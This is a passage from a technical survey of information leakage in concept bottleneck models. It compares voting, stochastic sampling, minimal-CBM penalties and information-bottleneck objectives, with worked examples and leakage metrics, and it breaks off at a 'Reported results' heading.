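Suppose five passes give one image probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.96, and another image 0.75, 0.80, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.80. The averages are 0.94 and 0.78, so a label predictor that receives them can tell the images apart. With voting, both concept values are 1, because every probability is above 0.5. A third image with probabilities on either side of 0.5 might get three votes out of five, and its value of 0.6 would still reflect uncertainty.

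Lockhart and colleagues tested both versions on six datasets. Four of them consist of points in a plane, with one yes/no concept and a label of 0 or 1:

- Blobs has four clusters, one for each combination of concept and label, so the concept says nothing about the label.
- NoConceptBlobs has points for which the concept is always false.
- AmbiguousBlobs is like Blobs, but two of the clusters lie close to the boundary between the concept's two values and overlap slightly.
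- OverlappingBlobs has clear concepts for points with label 1. The points with label 0 come from clusters that lie on top of each other, so nobody could tell from their position whether the concept is true.

The other two are versions of the digit-parity test, one without the digits that the concepts name and one with all ten. The label predictor was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the most common label among the three training examples with the most similar concept values. It can detect almost any pattern in those values, and using it meant the researchers did not have to worry about whether a second network had trained properly.

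The table shows average label accuracy over 20 runs for the point datasets and 10 for the digits.

| Dataset | Hard | Soft | Soft, averaged over dropout | Votes, averaged over dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs | 0.495 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.497 |
| NoConceptBlobs | 0.474 | 0.981 | 0.979 | 0.487 |
| AmbiguousBlobs | 0.486 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.595 |
| OverlappingBlobs | 0.519 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.952 |
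| Digit parity | 0.505 | 0.673 | 0.649 | 0.502 |
| Digit parity, all digits | 0.596 | 0.642 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Averaging soft outputs hardly reduces the leak. On Blobs, when the concept is false, the cluster at distance 2 from the concept boundary has label 0 and the cluster at distance 1 has label 1. When the concept is true, the cluster at distance 1 has label 0 and the cluster at distance 2 has label 1. The probability depends on the distance, so it reveals the label even after averaging. Voting removes the information about distance as long as all the passes fall on the same side of the boundary, and accuracy drops to chance.

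In the test with all ten digits, the two concepts identify only two of the digits, and a predictor can only guess whether the other eight are odd or even. With equal numbers of each digit, the true concepts therefore allow at most 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60% accuracy. Hard concepts and votes both came within half a percentage point of this limit, while both soft versions exceeded it.

Voting works on Blobs partly because a vote share is a coarse measurement. If the raw score varies between passes with a roughly normal distribution, the expected vote share depends only on how many standard deviations the mean score lies from the boundary. For clusters 3 and 6 standard deviations away, the expected shares are 0.9987 and practically 1. With 50 passes, the votes are unanimous for about 93% of points in the nearer cluster and for nearly every point in the farther one, so the two clusters are hard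 to tell apart. With 10,000 passes, each point in the nearer cluster would get about 13 dissenting votes and each point in the farther one almost none. Adding passes therefore improves the uncertainty estimate but also restores the leak.

### Is informative uncertainty a leak?

On OverlappingBlobs, voting raised accuracy from 0.519 to 0.952, with individual runs ranging from 0.698 to 1.000. Lockhart and colleagues regard this increase as a benefit because they designed the dataset so that a model that can detect its own uncertainty can predict the label. If the passes give different values for the concept, the point probably has label 0.

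This view has some merit. A reader would correctly take a vote share near 0.5 to mean that the model is uncertain whether the concept is true. If the reader also knew that the label predictor uses this uncertainty, they could follow its reasoning. In the code for cats and dogs, however, no reader would guess that 0.97 stands for "dog".

The gain is still leakage as defined here. In Blobs, the concept is true equally often for both labels, so its true value can give only 50% accuracy, and the extra 45 points must come from something else. The accuracy-based measure that Kalampalikis and colleagues use would count all 45 points as leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that soft values give about the label beyond what hard values give, which would also include the gain.

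This leak does the same practical harm as others. Suppose a species lives in dense foliage that often hides its wings in photographs. Uncertainty about "black wings" then helps to identify the species, but the real clue is the foliage, which is not on the concept list. Interventions would also fail. If an expert knows the true concept for a point in the overlapping clusters and changes its vote share from 0.5 to 1, the point looks like one with a clear concept, and the classifier would change its correct prediction of label 0 to label 1. Lockhart and colleagues did not test interventions.

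AmbiguousBlobs was also meant to make uncertainty about the concept useful for predicting the label, but voting reached only 0.595. The dataset description may explain why. According to the text, overlap indicates label 1, but the cluster centres, listed in the same order as for Blobs, put one cluster of each label near the boundary. Uncertainty about the concept would then be of little help in predicting the label.

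*Learn to explain yourself, when you can* (2022) introduces a model that can decline to predict a concept. It cites the dropout method but takes a stricter approach, ruling out leakage by training the label predictor independently and passing it hard concepts instead of probabilities.

### Stochastic concept bottleneck models

*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna et al., 2024) uses sampling mainly to make interventions more effective. If a user tells an ordinary CBM that a bird's main colour is yellow, the model's estimate for "yellow crown" stays the same, although the two often occur together. The stochastic CBM represents such relationships with a joint normal distribution over the raw scores of all the concepts.

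For each input, the network predicts each concept's mean score and a covariance matrix that describes how the scores vary together. The model draws 100 sets of scores from the distribution these define, converts each score into a probability with a sigmoid, and uses that probability to draw a 0 or a 1. It gives each set of 0s and 1s to a linear label predictor and averages the 100 predictions. Sampling is fast because one draw can cover all the concepts in a set. On CUB, the autoregressive model of Havasi and colleagues took 15 times as long to make predictions.

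The covariance matrix can vary by input or be shared across all inputs. Letting it vary gave better accuracy, but a shared matrix is easier to inspect. Either way, the number of entries grows with the square of the number of concepts, and the 112 concepts in CUB require 6,328 distinct entries.

The training loss has three parts. The first rewards the model for giving the true set of concepts a high probability, and the second rewards correct labels. The third discourages direct dependencies between concepts by penalising the off-diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrix.

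Vandenhirtz and colleagues train the concept predictor and the label predictor jointly, so the label loss has to pass back through the random draws, as it does in the side channel of Havasi and colleagues. Instead of their REINFORCE estimator, the stochastic CBM uses a method from Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, in a variant known as straight-through:

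1. The program adds random noise to the raw score and outputs 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. With suitably distributed noise, the chance of a 1 equals the sigmoid of the score.
2. To calculate the slope, the program acts as if the output had been the sigmoid of the sum divided by a number called the temperature, which is a smooth function.

For example, a score of 0.4 and noise of −0.1 add up to 0.3, so the label predictor receives a 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the smooth version is 0.65, with a slope of 0.46. Training uses this slope to adjust the score, so the adjustment is approximate. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) explains that a lower temperature reduces the systematic error in the slopes but makes them vary more from draw to draw.

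### Interventions that spread to other concepts

When a user corrects a concept, the stochastic CBM moves its raw score and updates the other scores with the standard formula for a conditional normal distribution. The mean of the remaining scores shifts by

Σ_rs Σ_ss⁻¹ (η′ − μ)

where μ holds the old mean scores of the corrected concepts, η′ their new scores, Σ_ss the covariances among the corrected concepts, and Σ_rs the covariances between the remaining concepts and the corrected ones.

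To correct a concept to "present", Koh and colleagues set its score to the 95th percentile of the training scores. If the model had already given the concept a higher score, the correction would lower it and pull related concepts in the wrong direction. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead choose the score that best supports the correction within a 99% confidence region around the prediction, and they let the score move only toward the corrected value. For a single correction, this shifts the score by 2.58 standard deviations.

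Suppose "yellow main colour" and "yellow crown" have mean scores of −1 and −0.5, variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. Confirming the main colour raises its score by 2.58, to 1.58. The crown's mean score rises by 0.8 × 2.58 ≈ 2.06, to 1.56. The probability of a yellow crown at the mean score rises from 0.38 to 0.83. The label predictor receives a 1 for the main colour and new random draws for the crown.

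On CUB, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a synthetic dataset, the stochastic CBM's label accuracy rose faster with the first few corrections than the other models' did. Before any corrections, it was about as accurate as they were. With a separate covariance matrix for each input, it predicted 69.9% of CUB labels correctly, against 67.7% for a jointly trained hard CBM and 69.2% for the autoregressive model.

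*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna et al., 2025) adds the covariances to a CBM that has already been trained. The rest of the model stays frozen, so training the addition on CUB took 12 minutes, compared with about two hours for the original CBM. With one covariance matrix for all inputs, label accuracy rose from 67.4% to 68.4%, while concept accuracy stayed at 94.9%. The paper does not measure leakage, but a shared matrix cannot carry information about a particular photograph, so the added covariances do not create a new path for leakage.

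### How averaged draws can leak

Vandenhirtz et al. write that their stochastic CBM follows Havasi et al. in using hard concepts to prevent leakage. But Havasi et al. also trained the label predictor on the true concepts, whereas the stochastic CBM trains it on concepts sampled from its own predictions.

Suppose that classes A and B are equally common and that half the animals in each class face left, so the concept "faces left" is unrelated to the class. Suppose also that the photographs are too blurred to show which way an animal faces, so the correct probability is always 0.5. Joint training can still move the predicted probability to 0.6 for class A and 0.4 for class B.

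A label predictor trained on single draws learns that a 1 comes from class A 60% of the time and a 0 comes from class A 40% of the time. It therefore outputs a probability for class A of 0.6 after a 1 and 0.4 after a 0. Over many draws, the average output is

- for an image of class A: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52
- for an image of class B: 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48

The difference is small but consistent. A threshold of 0.5 would separate the classes correctly 60% of the time with a single draw, about 98% of the time with 100 draws, and perfectly with enough draws. A label predictor trained on the true concepts would output 0.5 whether or not the animal faced left, so its average would be 0.5 for every image and the code would be useless.

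The loss in the stochastic CBM rewards this code even more, because it averages the label predictions before taking the logarithm. The best label predictor outputs 1 when the sampled concept is 1 and 0 when it is 0, so its average predictions are 0.6 and 0.4. The code lowers the label loss from 0.69 to 0.51 and raises the concept loss only from 0.69 to 0.71. If both losses have equal weight, as they did in the main experiments, the total is lowest with concept probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

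Encoding extra information in a concept's probability adds little to the concept loss when the concept isn't visible in the image. If an image clearly showed an animal facing left, lowering the predicted probability of "facing left" from 0.99 to 0.6 would add 0.5 to the concept loss for that image. Sampling therefore blocks leakage better for concepts the model predicts with high confidence than for uncertain ones.

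Even so, sampling can leave part of the code for cats and dogs intact. Suppose the probabilities for "fur" and "tail" are 0.99 and 0.97 for a cat, and 0.97 and 0.99 for a dog. Most draws are 1 for both concepts and don't help tell the animals apart. In about 4% of draws, only one concept is 1, and for a cat that concept is "fur" three times out of four. A label predictor trained on the draws can learn this pattern. With 100 draws per image, it could identify the animal about 84% of the time, compared with only 50% from the true concepts.

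Averaging the predictions prevents the kind of leakage that voting allowed on OverlappingBlobs. With one concept, the average prediction varies linearly with the concept's probability, so the prediction at 0.5 lies halfway between the predictions at 0 and 1. The label predictor therefore cannot single out uncertain inputs. With several concepts, the average depends on products of their probabilities, which gives the model more freedom.

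Whether sampling blocks leakage depends on how the label predictor is trained. Under independent training, the label predictor is not trained on sampled concepts, so it cannot learn to extract extra information from them. That information may still influence a prediction by accident if it shifts the probability of a relevant concept. Under sequential training, the label predictor can learn to use any extra information that the frozen concept predictor happens to pass on. Under joint training, the label loss can also train the concept predictor to pass on such information.

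### Evidence from trained models

Vandenhirtz and colleagues did not measure leakage, so their experiments do not show how often this happens. They measured accuracy, the effect of interventions and how well the concept probabilities matched actual frequencies. They suspect leakage in a competing model that represents each concept with a list of numbers, because it responded less well to corrections and because, on CIFAR-10, it had the lowest concept accuracy (85.1%) but the highest label accuracy (72.2%). The stochastic CBM reached 86.0% and 71.7%.

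One result from Vandenhirtz and colleagues is compatible with leakage. The autoregressive model matched or outperformed the stochastic CBM once users had corrected nearly all the concepts. They attribute this to the autoregressive model's independent training, in which its label predictor learned from true concepts. When every concept is corrected, the two models differ only in their label predictors. The stochastic CBM's label predictor may have learned to use extra information in the sampled concepts, or it may just have adapted to ordinary concept errors.

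Later results suggest that little surplus information reaches the label predictor. Marcou and colleagues describe the stochastic CBM as non-leaky because its label predictor receives only 0s and 1s. On their animal photographs with nine concepts, it reached 68.4% accuracy, below the 76.2% of a linear classifier given the true concepts. A model that represents each concept as a list of numbers reached 91.9%. On CUB with 22 concepts, the figures were 49.0%, 84.9% and 64.8%. Concept errors could be hiding a small leak in the stochastic CBM, but not one close in size to the other model's. Almudévar and colleagues probed the stochastic CBM's raw scores and found that the surplus information remains inside the network.

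The protection comes from reducing each concept to 0 or 1, and sampling alone does not provide it. ProbCBM, another probabilistic model, samples a list of numbers for each concept. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four models in a single run, and ProbCBM had the highest leakage. Its task leakage was 0.108, against 0.052 for an ordinary CBM, and its inter-concept leakage was 0.041, against 0.012.

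Vandenhirtz and colleagues note that their model could also be trained independently. Comparing independently and jointly trained versions that use the same concept predictor design and the same incomplete concept list would show how much label accuracy depends on extra information encoded in the sampled concepts.

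## Minimal concept bottleneck models: penalising each concept's surplus information

Rounding and sampling stop surplus information from reaching the label predictor but leave it in the concept predictor's raw scores. Almudévar and colleagues try to remove it from those scores. Their minimal CBM keeps soft concepts and adds a training penalty on any information a concept's unit encodes beyond that concept. The penalty comes from the information bottleneck, an older principle for compressing data.

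### The information bottleneck principle

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, wanted to define the relevant part of a signal. One of their examples is speech. A recording holds far more information than a transcript, so an engineer can compress it heavily without losing the words. But someone who wants to identify the speaker needs a different compression. The principle therefore starts with a second variable that determines what is relevant. If X is the signal, Y the second variable and Z the compressed signal, the best compression minimises

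I(Z; X) − β · I(Z; Y)

The first term measures how much information Z retains about the signal, and the second measures how much it retains about Y. The number β sets how much more detail about the signal Z can keep for each extra bit of information about Y. At β = 0, giving every signal the same code minimises the objective. As β grows, the codes become more detailed. Tishby and colleagues note that no single trade-off is right.

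They also derive the form of the best compression. It gives signal x the code z with a probability proportional to

p(z) · exp(−β · KL(p(y | x) ‖ p(y | z)))

The KL divergence is small when x and z lead to similar predictions of Y, so signals that lead to the same prediction tend to share a code, even if they differ in other ways. Suppose Y is "black wings". If every photograph shows the wings clearly, two codes are enough. Photographs in which the wing colour is unclear lead to different predictions, and at a high β they get separate codes.

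This solution requires the joint distribution of X and Y, which nobody knows for photographs. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016) made the principle usable in neural networks. A network outputs a normal distribution over Z for each input, and simpler distributions replace those that are too hard to compute. This replaces both terms with bounds that can be estimated from samples.

Information about Y is also information about X, so the first term penalises what the second rewards. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, separates the two with the identity

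I(Z; X | Y) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; Y)

Suppose a unit encodes whether a bird has black wings and whether its beak is hooked. If these features are independent and each is present in half the birds, the unit carries two bits about the photograph. Given the wing colour, it carries one bit, and a penalty on the conditional quantity applies only to that bit. Fischer shows that the two objectives are equivalent once the weights are adjusted. The conditional term has the advantage of a known target, zero, so its size measures the remaining surplus.

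Fischer used the label as Y and aimed to make classifiers more robust. Minimal CBMs use the same quantity but replace the label with a concept. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead penalises all the information that the concept layer carries about the input.

### Predicting a concept and encoding nothing else

Because the concept loss does not limit what else a unit encodes, Almudévar and colleagues argue that CBMs never had a true bottleneck. They therefore add a second requirement for each concept j:

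I(Z_j; X | C_j) = 0

where Z_j is the unit's value and C_j the true concept. Once the true wing colour is known, the unit must reveal nothing more about the photograph.

This requirement rules out both task leakage and inter-concept leakage. A unit can be related to the label and the other concepts only through the photograph, so if it contains no information about the photograph beyond what its own concept provides, it also contains no extra information about the label or the other concepts.

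Unlike whitening, this penalty can leave legitimate correlations between units in place. If "black wings" and "black tail" are each true half the time and have a correlation of 0.8, units that encode only these concepts will also be correlated. For example, if each unit's value is +3 when its concept is true and −3 when it is false, plus independent noise of variance 1, the correlation between the units is 0.72.

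The requirement also addresses a weakness of GlanceNets. They have a separate prototype for each class, so their units can encode the class without increasing the KL penalty. A minimal CBM has one prototype for "fur", whatever the animal, so giving cats and dogs different scores for it increases the penalty.

### From mutual information to a squared distance

For each image x, the network computes a mean f_j(x) for concept j, and Z_j is that mean plus normally distributed noise. The surplus information is then

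I(Z_j; X | C_j) = E[KL(p(z_j | x) ‖ p(z_j | c_j))]

The first distribution in the divergence is the network's output for one image, and the second is the mixture of its outputs for all images with the same concept value. If the unit encodes only wing colour, every black-winged bird produces the same distribution, and the divergence is zero. If it also encodes the beak, the outputs for hooked and straight beaks both differ from the mixture.

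The mixture covers the whole dataset and changes at every training step, so computing it would be slow. Almudévar and colleagues replace it with a small head, q(z_j | c_j), which predicts the unit's value from the true concept. This gives

I(Z_j; X | C_j) ≤ E[KL(p(z_j | x) ‖ q(z_j | c_j))]

The right-hand side exceeds the surplus by the average divergence between the mixture and the head's prediction, which is never negative. Lowering the right-hand side therefore lowers an upper bound on the surplus. Fischer uses the same construction and calls the head a backward encoder.

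If both distributions are normal with the same fixed variance σ², the divergence reduces to

(f_j(x) − m(c_j))² / (2σ²)

where m(c_j) is the value that the head predicts. For a yes/no concept, this prototype is +3 when the concept is true and −3 when it is false. With unit variance, a mean of 2.4 for a bird that does have black wings costs (3 − 2.4)²/2 = 0.18. The method's description keeps the prototypes fixed, although a footnote to the paper's settings calls the head a small neural network.

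Training minimises a weighted sum of the label loss, the concept loss and this penalty. The concept loss alone would let a unit encode extra information in the exact value of its raw score. For example, raw scores of 4 and 5 both predict a true concept well, but their penalties are 0.5 and 2 respectively.

The penalty need not reduce concept accuracy, because it also trains the unit to match its concept. If the means were exactly +3 and −3 and the noise had variance 1, the noisy value would have the wrong sign only 0.13% of the time.

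### Can a leak still pay for itself?

The penalty competes with the label loss, which rewards leakage when the concept list is incomplete. Suppose a model codes cats as 3.56 for "fur" and 2.44 for "tail", and dogs the other way round. These values are about as far apart as the logits of 0.99 and 0.97 in the earlier sampling example, but are centred on the prototype, 3. Each unit is 0.56 from its prototype, so the two penalties add up to 0.31. With noise of variance 1 in each unit, the label predictor can identify the animal 79% of the time, and its label loss falls from 0.69 to about 0.45. This reduction of 0.24 is smaller than the added penalty, so the code increases the total loss.

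Leakage can't lower the total loss if the penalty has at least the same weight as the label loss. It can lower the label loss below what the true concepts allow by at most the information that the units add about the label. That amount is at most what they add about the image, which is at most the sum of the penalties if the noise in each unit is independent. The bound also covers codes spread over several units, such as the comparison of "fur" with "tail". With the penalty at half the weight of the label loss, however, the cat-and-dog code would still lower the total loss, because it would add a weighted penalty of 0.16 but reduce the label loss by 0.24.

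This protection depends on the noise. If the means are 3.1 and 2.9, the total penalty is only 0.01, and the noisy values identify the animal 56% of the time. A label predictor given the means without noise could identify it every time, so switching the noise off after training removes the guarantee. A probe that reads the means can also find more surplus information than one that reads the noisy values.

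### Concepts that the image does not settle

The average penalty cannot reach zero if the photograph leaves a concept in doubt. Suppose part of a wing is hidden, and 90% of birds in such photographs have black wings. If the unit's mean is 3, the penalty is 0 for the black-winged birds and 18 for the rest, or 1.8 on average. The lowest average penalty is 1.62, when the mean is 2.4. In general, the average penalty for a concept with probability p is lowest when the mean is 3(2p − 1), so the mean again encodes a soft probability.

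The unit's value then reveals how clearly the photograph shows the concept. At p = 0.5, the mean is 0, well away from both prototypes, so a label predictor can recognise uncertain cases. Voting allowed the same leak on OverlappingBlobs in the tests by Lockhart and colleagues. A stronger penalty would not stop it, because the leak comes from pulling the unit towards the expected prototype.

Requiring a unit to carry no surplus information is very strict when the model makes mistakes. If it mistakes shadows for black wings, its errors carry information about shadows that the true wing colour does not. The unit can then avoid all surplus information only by ignoring the image.

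### Writing in a corrected concept

An ordinary CBM predicts a concept from a unit's value, but an intervention has to find a value for a known concept. By Bayes' theorem, the distribution of values for a given concept depends on how common each value is overall, which an ordinary CBM does not model. Koh and colleagues instead used the 5th and 95th percentiles of the training scores.

Those percentiles can contain leaked information. If the scores for "fur" are about 4 for cats and 5 for dogs, the 95th percentile is close to 5, so someone who confirms that a cat has fur would give it a score typical of a dog.

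A minimal CBM already has the distribution an intervention needs, because the head predicts the unit's value from the true concept. A person who confirms "fur" sets the unit to +3, whatever the animal. If training has succeeded, the label predictor has often received values near +3 for animals with fur, and the correction removes no hidden information. Almudévar and colleagues therefore argue that interventions have a sound basis in probability theory in minimal CBMs but not in ordinary ones.

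The benefit is smaller for uncertain concepts. As with vote shares, correcting a concept to its true value can remove useful information if the label predictor has learned to use the uncertainty.

### The Uncertainty Reduction Ratio

To measure the surplus, Almudévar and colleagues use facts about the image that they have left off the concept list. Their Uncertainty Reduction Ratio (URR) is the share of the remaining uncertainty about such a fact that the units remove once the true concepts are known. With N for the unlisted fact, Z for all the units and C for all the true concepts, one can write it as

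URR = (H(N | C) − H(N | C, Z)) / H(N | C)

Suppose the wall behind an object has one of four equally common colours, unrelated to the listed concepts. The true concepts leave two bits of uncertainty about the wall colour. If the units reduce this to 1.5 bits, the URR is 25%. A URR of 0% means that the units reveal nothing more about the colour, and 100% that they reveal it completely.

This measure can detect information unrelated to the label. In the earlier Shapes3D test, the raw scores revealed something about the unlisted floor and wall colours, even though these vary independently of the object's shape. The colours could not help to predict the label, so an incentive to predict it cannot explain this surplus. The surplus is more like the accidental leakage that Mahinpei and colleagues found in frozen concept predictors.

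Researchers have to estimate the entropies by training probes, and a probe's expected loss on new data is never below the true entropy. A poor probe of the units therefore makes the URR too low, while a poor probe of the true concepts makes it too high. On datasets with independent factors, the entropy given the true concepts is known exactly, so only a poor probe of the units matters. A URR of 0.0% then means that the probe found no surplus information, but a different probe might still find some that is encoded in a complicated way.

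### Results on five datasets

Almudévar and colleagues compared seven kinds of model on five datasets, including MPI3D, Shapes3D, CIFAR-10 and CUB. The penalty's effect on the URR differed widely. The table gives percentages.

| Dataset | URR, ordinary CBM | URR, minimal CBM |
|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 17.6 |
| CUB | 3.8 | 2.4 |

On MPI3D, a set of images of objects held by a robot arm, the strongest penalty removed all the surplus information that the probes could detect, and label accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. A successful method should cause such a fall when the concept list is badly incomplete, so the fall and the URR together are good evidence of removal. Almost all of the ordinary CBM's success came from information that its concept names did not cover, so a user who trusted its explanations would have been misled on most images.

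On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the penalty removed only about a twentieth of the surplus. This may be because the concepts are more uncertain in CIFAR-10's small photographs than in MPI3D, where the objects and colours are easy to recognise. In tests by Vandenhirtz and colleagues, the concept predictors got only about 86% of the CIFAR-10 concept values right. When an image does not clearly show a concept's value, even a perfectly trained unit keeps some surplus. If this explanation is right, the URR should be lower on images whose concepts the model predicts with high confidence.

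On CUB, the penalty removed more than a third of the surplus, but the surplus was small to begin with. Concept accuracy is higher on CUB than on CIFAR-10, at about 95% in the models of Hoffmann and colleagues. A small surplus alongside high accuracy also fits the explanation, although bird attributes are so closely related that the listed ones may leave few other facts for a unit to leak.

### Comparison with hard and energy-based models

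Autoregressive and stochastic CBMs do poorly on the URR because it measures the surplus information in their raw scores, which their label predictors never receive. Their label accuracy on MPI3D was 24.2%, slightly below the 24.9% of the minimal CBM with the strongest penalty, so little of the surplus can have reached their label predictors. If the only aim is to make the label depend on the named concepts, the MPI3D results give no reason to prefer the minimal CBM to a hard one.

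Unlike rounding, a minimal CBM with a low URR protects users from surplus information when they read the scores directly or train a new label predictor on them.

The comparison also depends on how the hard models produce their 0s and 1s. The original versions draw many random samples for each image, but Almudévar and colleagues describe a fixed threshold of 0.5 in their appendix. This threshold removes the difference between 0.99 and 0.97 but preserves a code whose values fall on either side of 0.5. In the earlier example of blurred animals, it would turn the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for "faces left" into 1 and 0 and pass the class on perfectly. The low accuracy on MPI3D shows that the models used no such code there, but this result may not hold for photographs with many uncertain concepts.

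Leakage measures can disagree about energy-based CBMs, which score how well an image, its concepts and a label fit together. *Measuring What Matters* reports a task leakage of 0.0017 and no measurable inter-concept leakage for this kind of model, far less than for an ordinary CBM, but Almudévar and colleagues found a high URR for it on some datasets. The results are compatible because task and inter-concept leakage measure what the concept predictions reveal about the label and one another, while URR measures information about facts not on the concept list. The low leakage scores do not mean that the concepts explain the model's predictions well. *Measuring What Matters* attributes these scores to the model predicting the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

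### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Almudévar and colleagues could calculate the URR because their datasets have labels for the facts they left off the list. In practice, people usually leave facts off because nobody has recorded them. In the cancer example from Parisini and colleagues, the hospital has no labels for whether the cancer has spread, so it cannot train a probe to check whether the "tumour grade" value encodes this. The hospital then has no direct way to tell whether a given penalty is strong enough.

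A developer who picks the penalty weight with the best label accuracy on held-out data will tend to pick one that allows leakage, because leakage can raise accuracy. On MPI3D, the leaking model was four times as accurate. A better target is the accuracy of a label predictor trained on the true concepts, which needs no labels beyond those every CBM already requires. If the CBM's accuracy is above that target, the penalty is too weak, but accuracy below it does not prove that the penalty is strong enough.

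The penalty also provides a check that needs no probe. Computed on held-out images with unit variance and no weight, it is an upper bound on the surplus information in each noisy unit, whatever that information is about. If the average penalty for "tumour grade" is 0.01, the unit carries at most 0.01 nats of surplus information, including any about tumour spread. Fischer recommends the corresponding quantity because it shows how far a model is from the ideal.

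A high value is much less informative. The hidden wing in the earlier example produces an average of 1.62 even if the model represents the uncertainty as well as possible, and most of that comes from the one bird in ten that does not have black wings. A model that encodes the species in its concept values could produce the same average. Checking only the images whose concepts are beyond doubt would help to distinguish these cases, but someone would first have to identify those images without relying on the model's confidence.

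## Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models: penalising information from the input

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, by Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, penalises all the information that the concept values carry about the input, whereas a minimal CBM penalises only what a concept's unit reveals beyond that concept. The researchers added this penalty to several existing kinds of CBM and report less leakage and higher label accuracy.

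### What the objective rewards

In these models, an image network turns the input X into features Z, another layer turns the features into concept values C, and the label predictor turns those into the label Y. Training is meant to maximise

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β · I(X; C)

The first term ties the concept values to the features, the second makes them useful for predicting the label, and the third limits what they retain about the input. In the third term, C must mean the model's own concept values, because training cannot change how much the true concepts depend on the input. In practice, the usual concept loss, which compares the model's concept values with the true concepts, replaces the first term.

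That replacement matters because, if the image network always gives the same features for the same image, the concept values carry exactly as much information about the image as about the features. The first and third terms then add up to (1 − β) · I(X; C), which rewards information about the input whenever β is below 1.

Even with the usual concept loss, the penalty has the weakness of applying equally to information that belongs to a concept and information that doesn't. Suppose half the birds in a dataset have black wings. A unit that encodes only whether a bird has black wings carries one bit, or 0.69 nats, of information about the photograph, which adds 0.35 to the loss at β = 0.5. One bit about the background adds the same amount.

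The I(C; Y) term rewards any information about the label in the concept values, including information that the true concepts do not convey, which is task leakage. In the example where "fur" and "tail" cannot separate cats from dogs, a code that reveals the animal lowers the label loss by up to 0.69. At β = 0.5 the code adds a penalty of only 0.35 and raises the concept loss slightly, so leaking still lowers the total loss. The same holds for any β clearly below 1. The penalty should work better against details that help predict neither the concepts nor the label, such as the colour of a wall behind an object.

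Minimal CBMs condition their penalty on the true concept, so it applies only to information beyond the wing colour. Developers can therefore raise its weight until leakage no longer lowers the total loss, whereas raising β here also penalises information about the concepts themselves.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, show how strongly a label loss can change concept values. They trained a model that computes each concept score from a small patch of the photograph, then fitted a linear classifier to the frozen scores. Adding a label loss to the model's training raised the share of birds the classifier identified from 43% to 55%, but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

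### Two training losses

Galliamov and colleagues derived two losses from the objective because its terms are hard to compute. Both losses require some randomness in the concept values, so two small added layers predict a mean and a spread σ for each concept's raw score. The model then adds random noise with spread σ to the mean.

**The bound version** replaces I(X; C) with I(Z; C), which is never smaller. This leaves (1 − β) · I(Z; C) + I(C; Y), and further bounds turn it into a loss to minimise:

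label loss + (1 − β) · (concept loss − H(C))

Here H(C) is the entropy of the concept values. Apart from that term, raising β only reduces the weight of the concept loss. Parisini and colleagues found that reducing this weight in an ordinary joint CBM tends to increase leakage.

Any protection must therefore come from the entropy term. This term is the sum of log σ over the concepts, so training rewards noisier scores. Noise can hide the small differences between scores that a leak depends on, although the model can partly offset this by spreading its means further apart.

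This loss was unstable at first. With the soft joint CBM on CUB, label accuracy was only 60.8%, and limiting the size of the training updates raised it to at most 66.3%. Galliamov and colleagues suspected that the entropy term was damaging the image network, so they stopped it from adjusting that network while still letting it adjust the layers above. Accuracy rose to 72.6%, and they used this version in their main experiments.

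**The estimator version** keeps the penalty explicit. Leaving out constants, its loss is

label loss + concept loss + β · I(X; C)

The estimate of I(X; C) is the average of log p(c | x) − log p(c). The first term reflects how likely the sampled concept scores are for their own image, and the second how likely they are across images in general, which the program approximates from a random sample of the training set. If the scores are equally likely for any image, the difference is zero. This version was stable without changes and reached 72.7% in the same test.

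### The Oracle and Niche Impurity Scores

Galliamov and colleagues measured leakage with two scores from *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023). Both scores use probes to predict the true concepts from the model's concept values, and measure the probes' success by AUC.

The Oracle Impurity Score looks at one concept value at a time. For every pair of concepts i and j, a small network predicts the true concept j from the model's value for concept i. The results form a table π(ĉ) with k rows and k columns, where k is the number of concepts. A second table, π(c), comes from probes that receive the true concept i instead. The score is

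OIS = 2 · ‖π(ĉ) − π(c)‖ / k

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This equals twice the root-mean-square difference between the two tables. The score is 0 when the model's values predict the concepts exactly as well as the true values do, and papers usually multiply it by 100. A score of 4.69 therefore means a typical AUC difference of about 0.023, and a score of 2.0 means about 0.010.

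Comparing with the true concepts accounts for natural correlations. But squaring the differences makes missing information count as much as surplus information, so predicting a concept badly raises a model's score, and improving concept prediction can lower the score without reducing leakage.

The Niche Impurity Score measures information about a concept that is spread over several of the model's values. For each concept, it excludes the values whose correlation with that concept exceeds a threshold, and a probe predicts the concept from the rest. The score is the probe's AUC, averaged over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. A score of 50% means the remaining values reveal nothing about the concepts. The score does not subtract what the true concepts would reveal about each other, so correlated concepts can raise it even when nothing leaks.

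Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested both scores on five correlated synthetic concepts. In a clean representation, each value was a random number between 0.95 and 1 for a true concept and between 0 and 0.05 for a false one. In a leaking representation, the exact position within that range also encoded the other four concepts. The Oracle score rose from 4.69 for the clean representation to 22.58 for the leaking one, while the Niche score rose only from 66.25 to 72.36. Several standard measures of disentanglement barely distinguished the two representations.

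Both scores test only for concepts on the list. If the value for "tumour grade" also encoded how far a cancer had spread, and spread was not on the list, neither score would detect it, because no probe tests for it.

### Reported results

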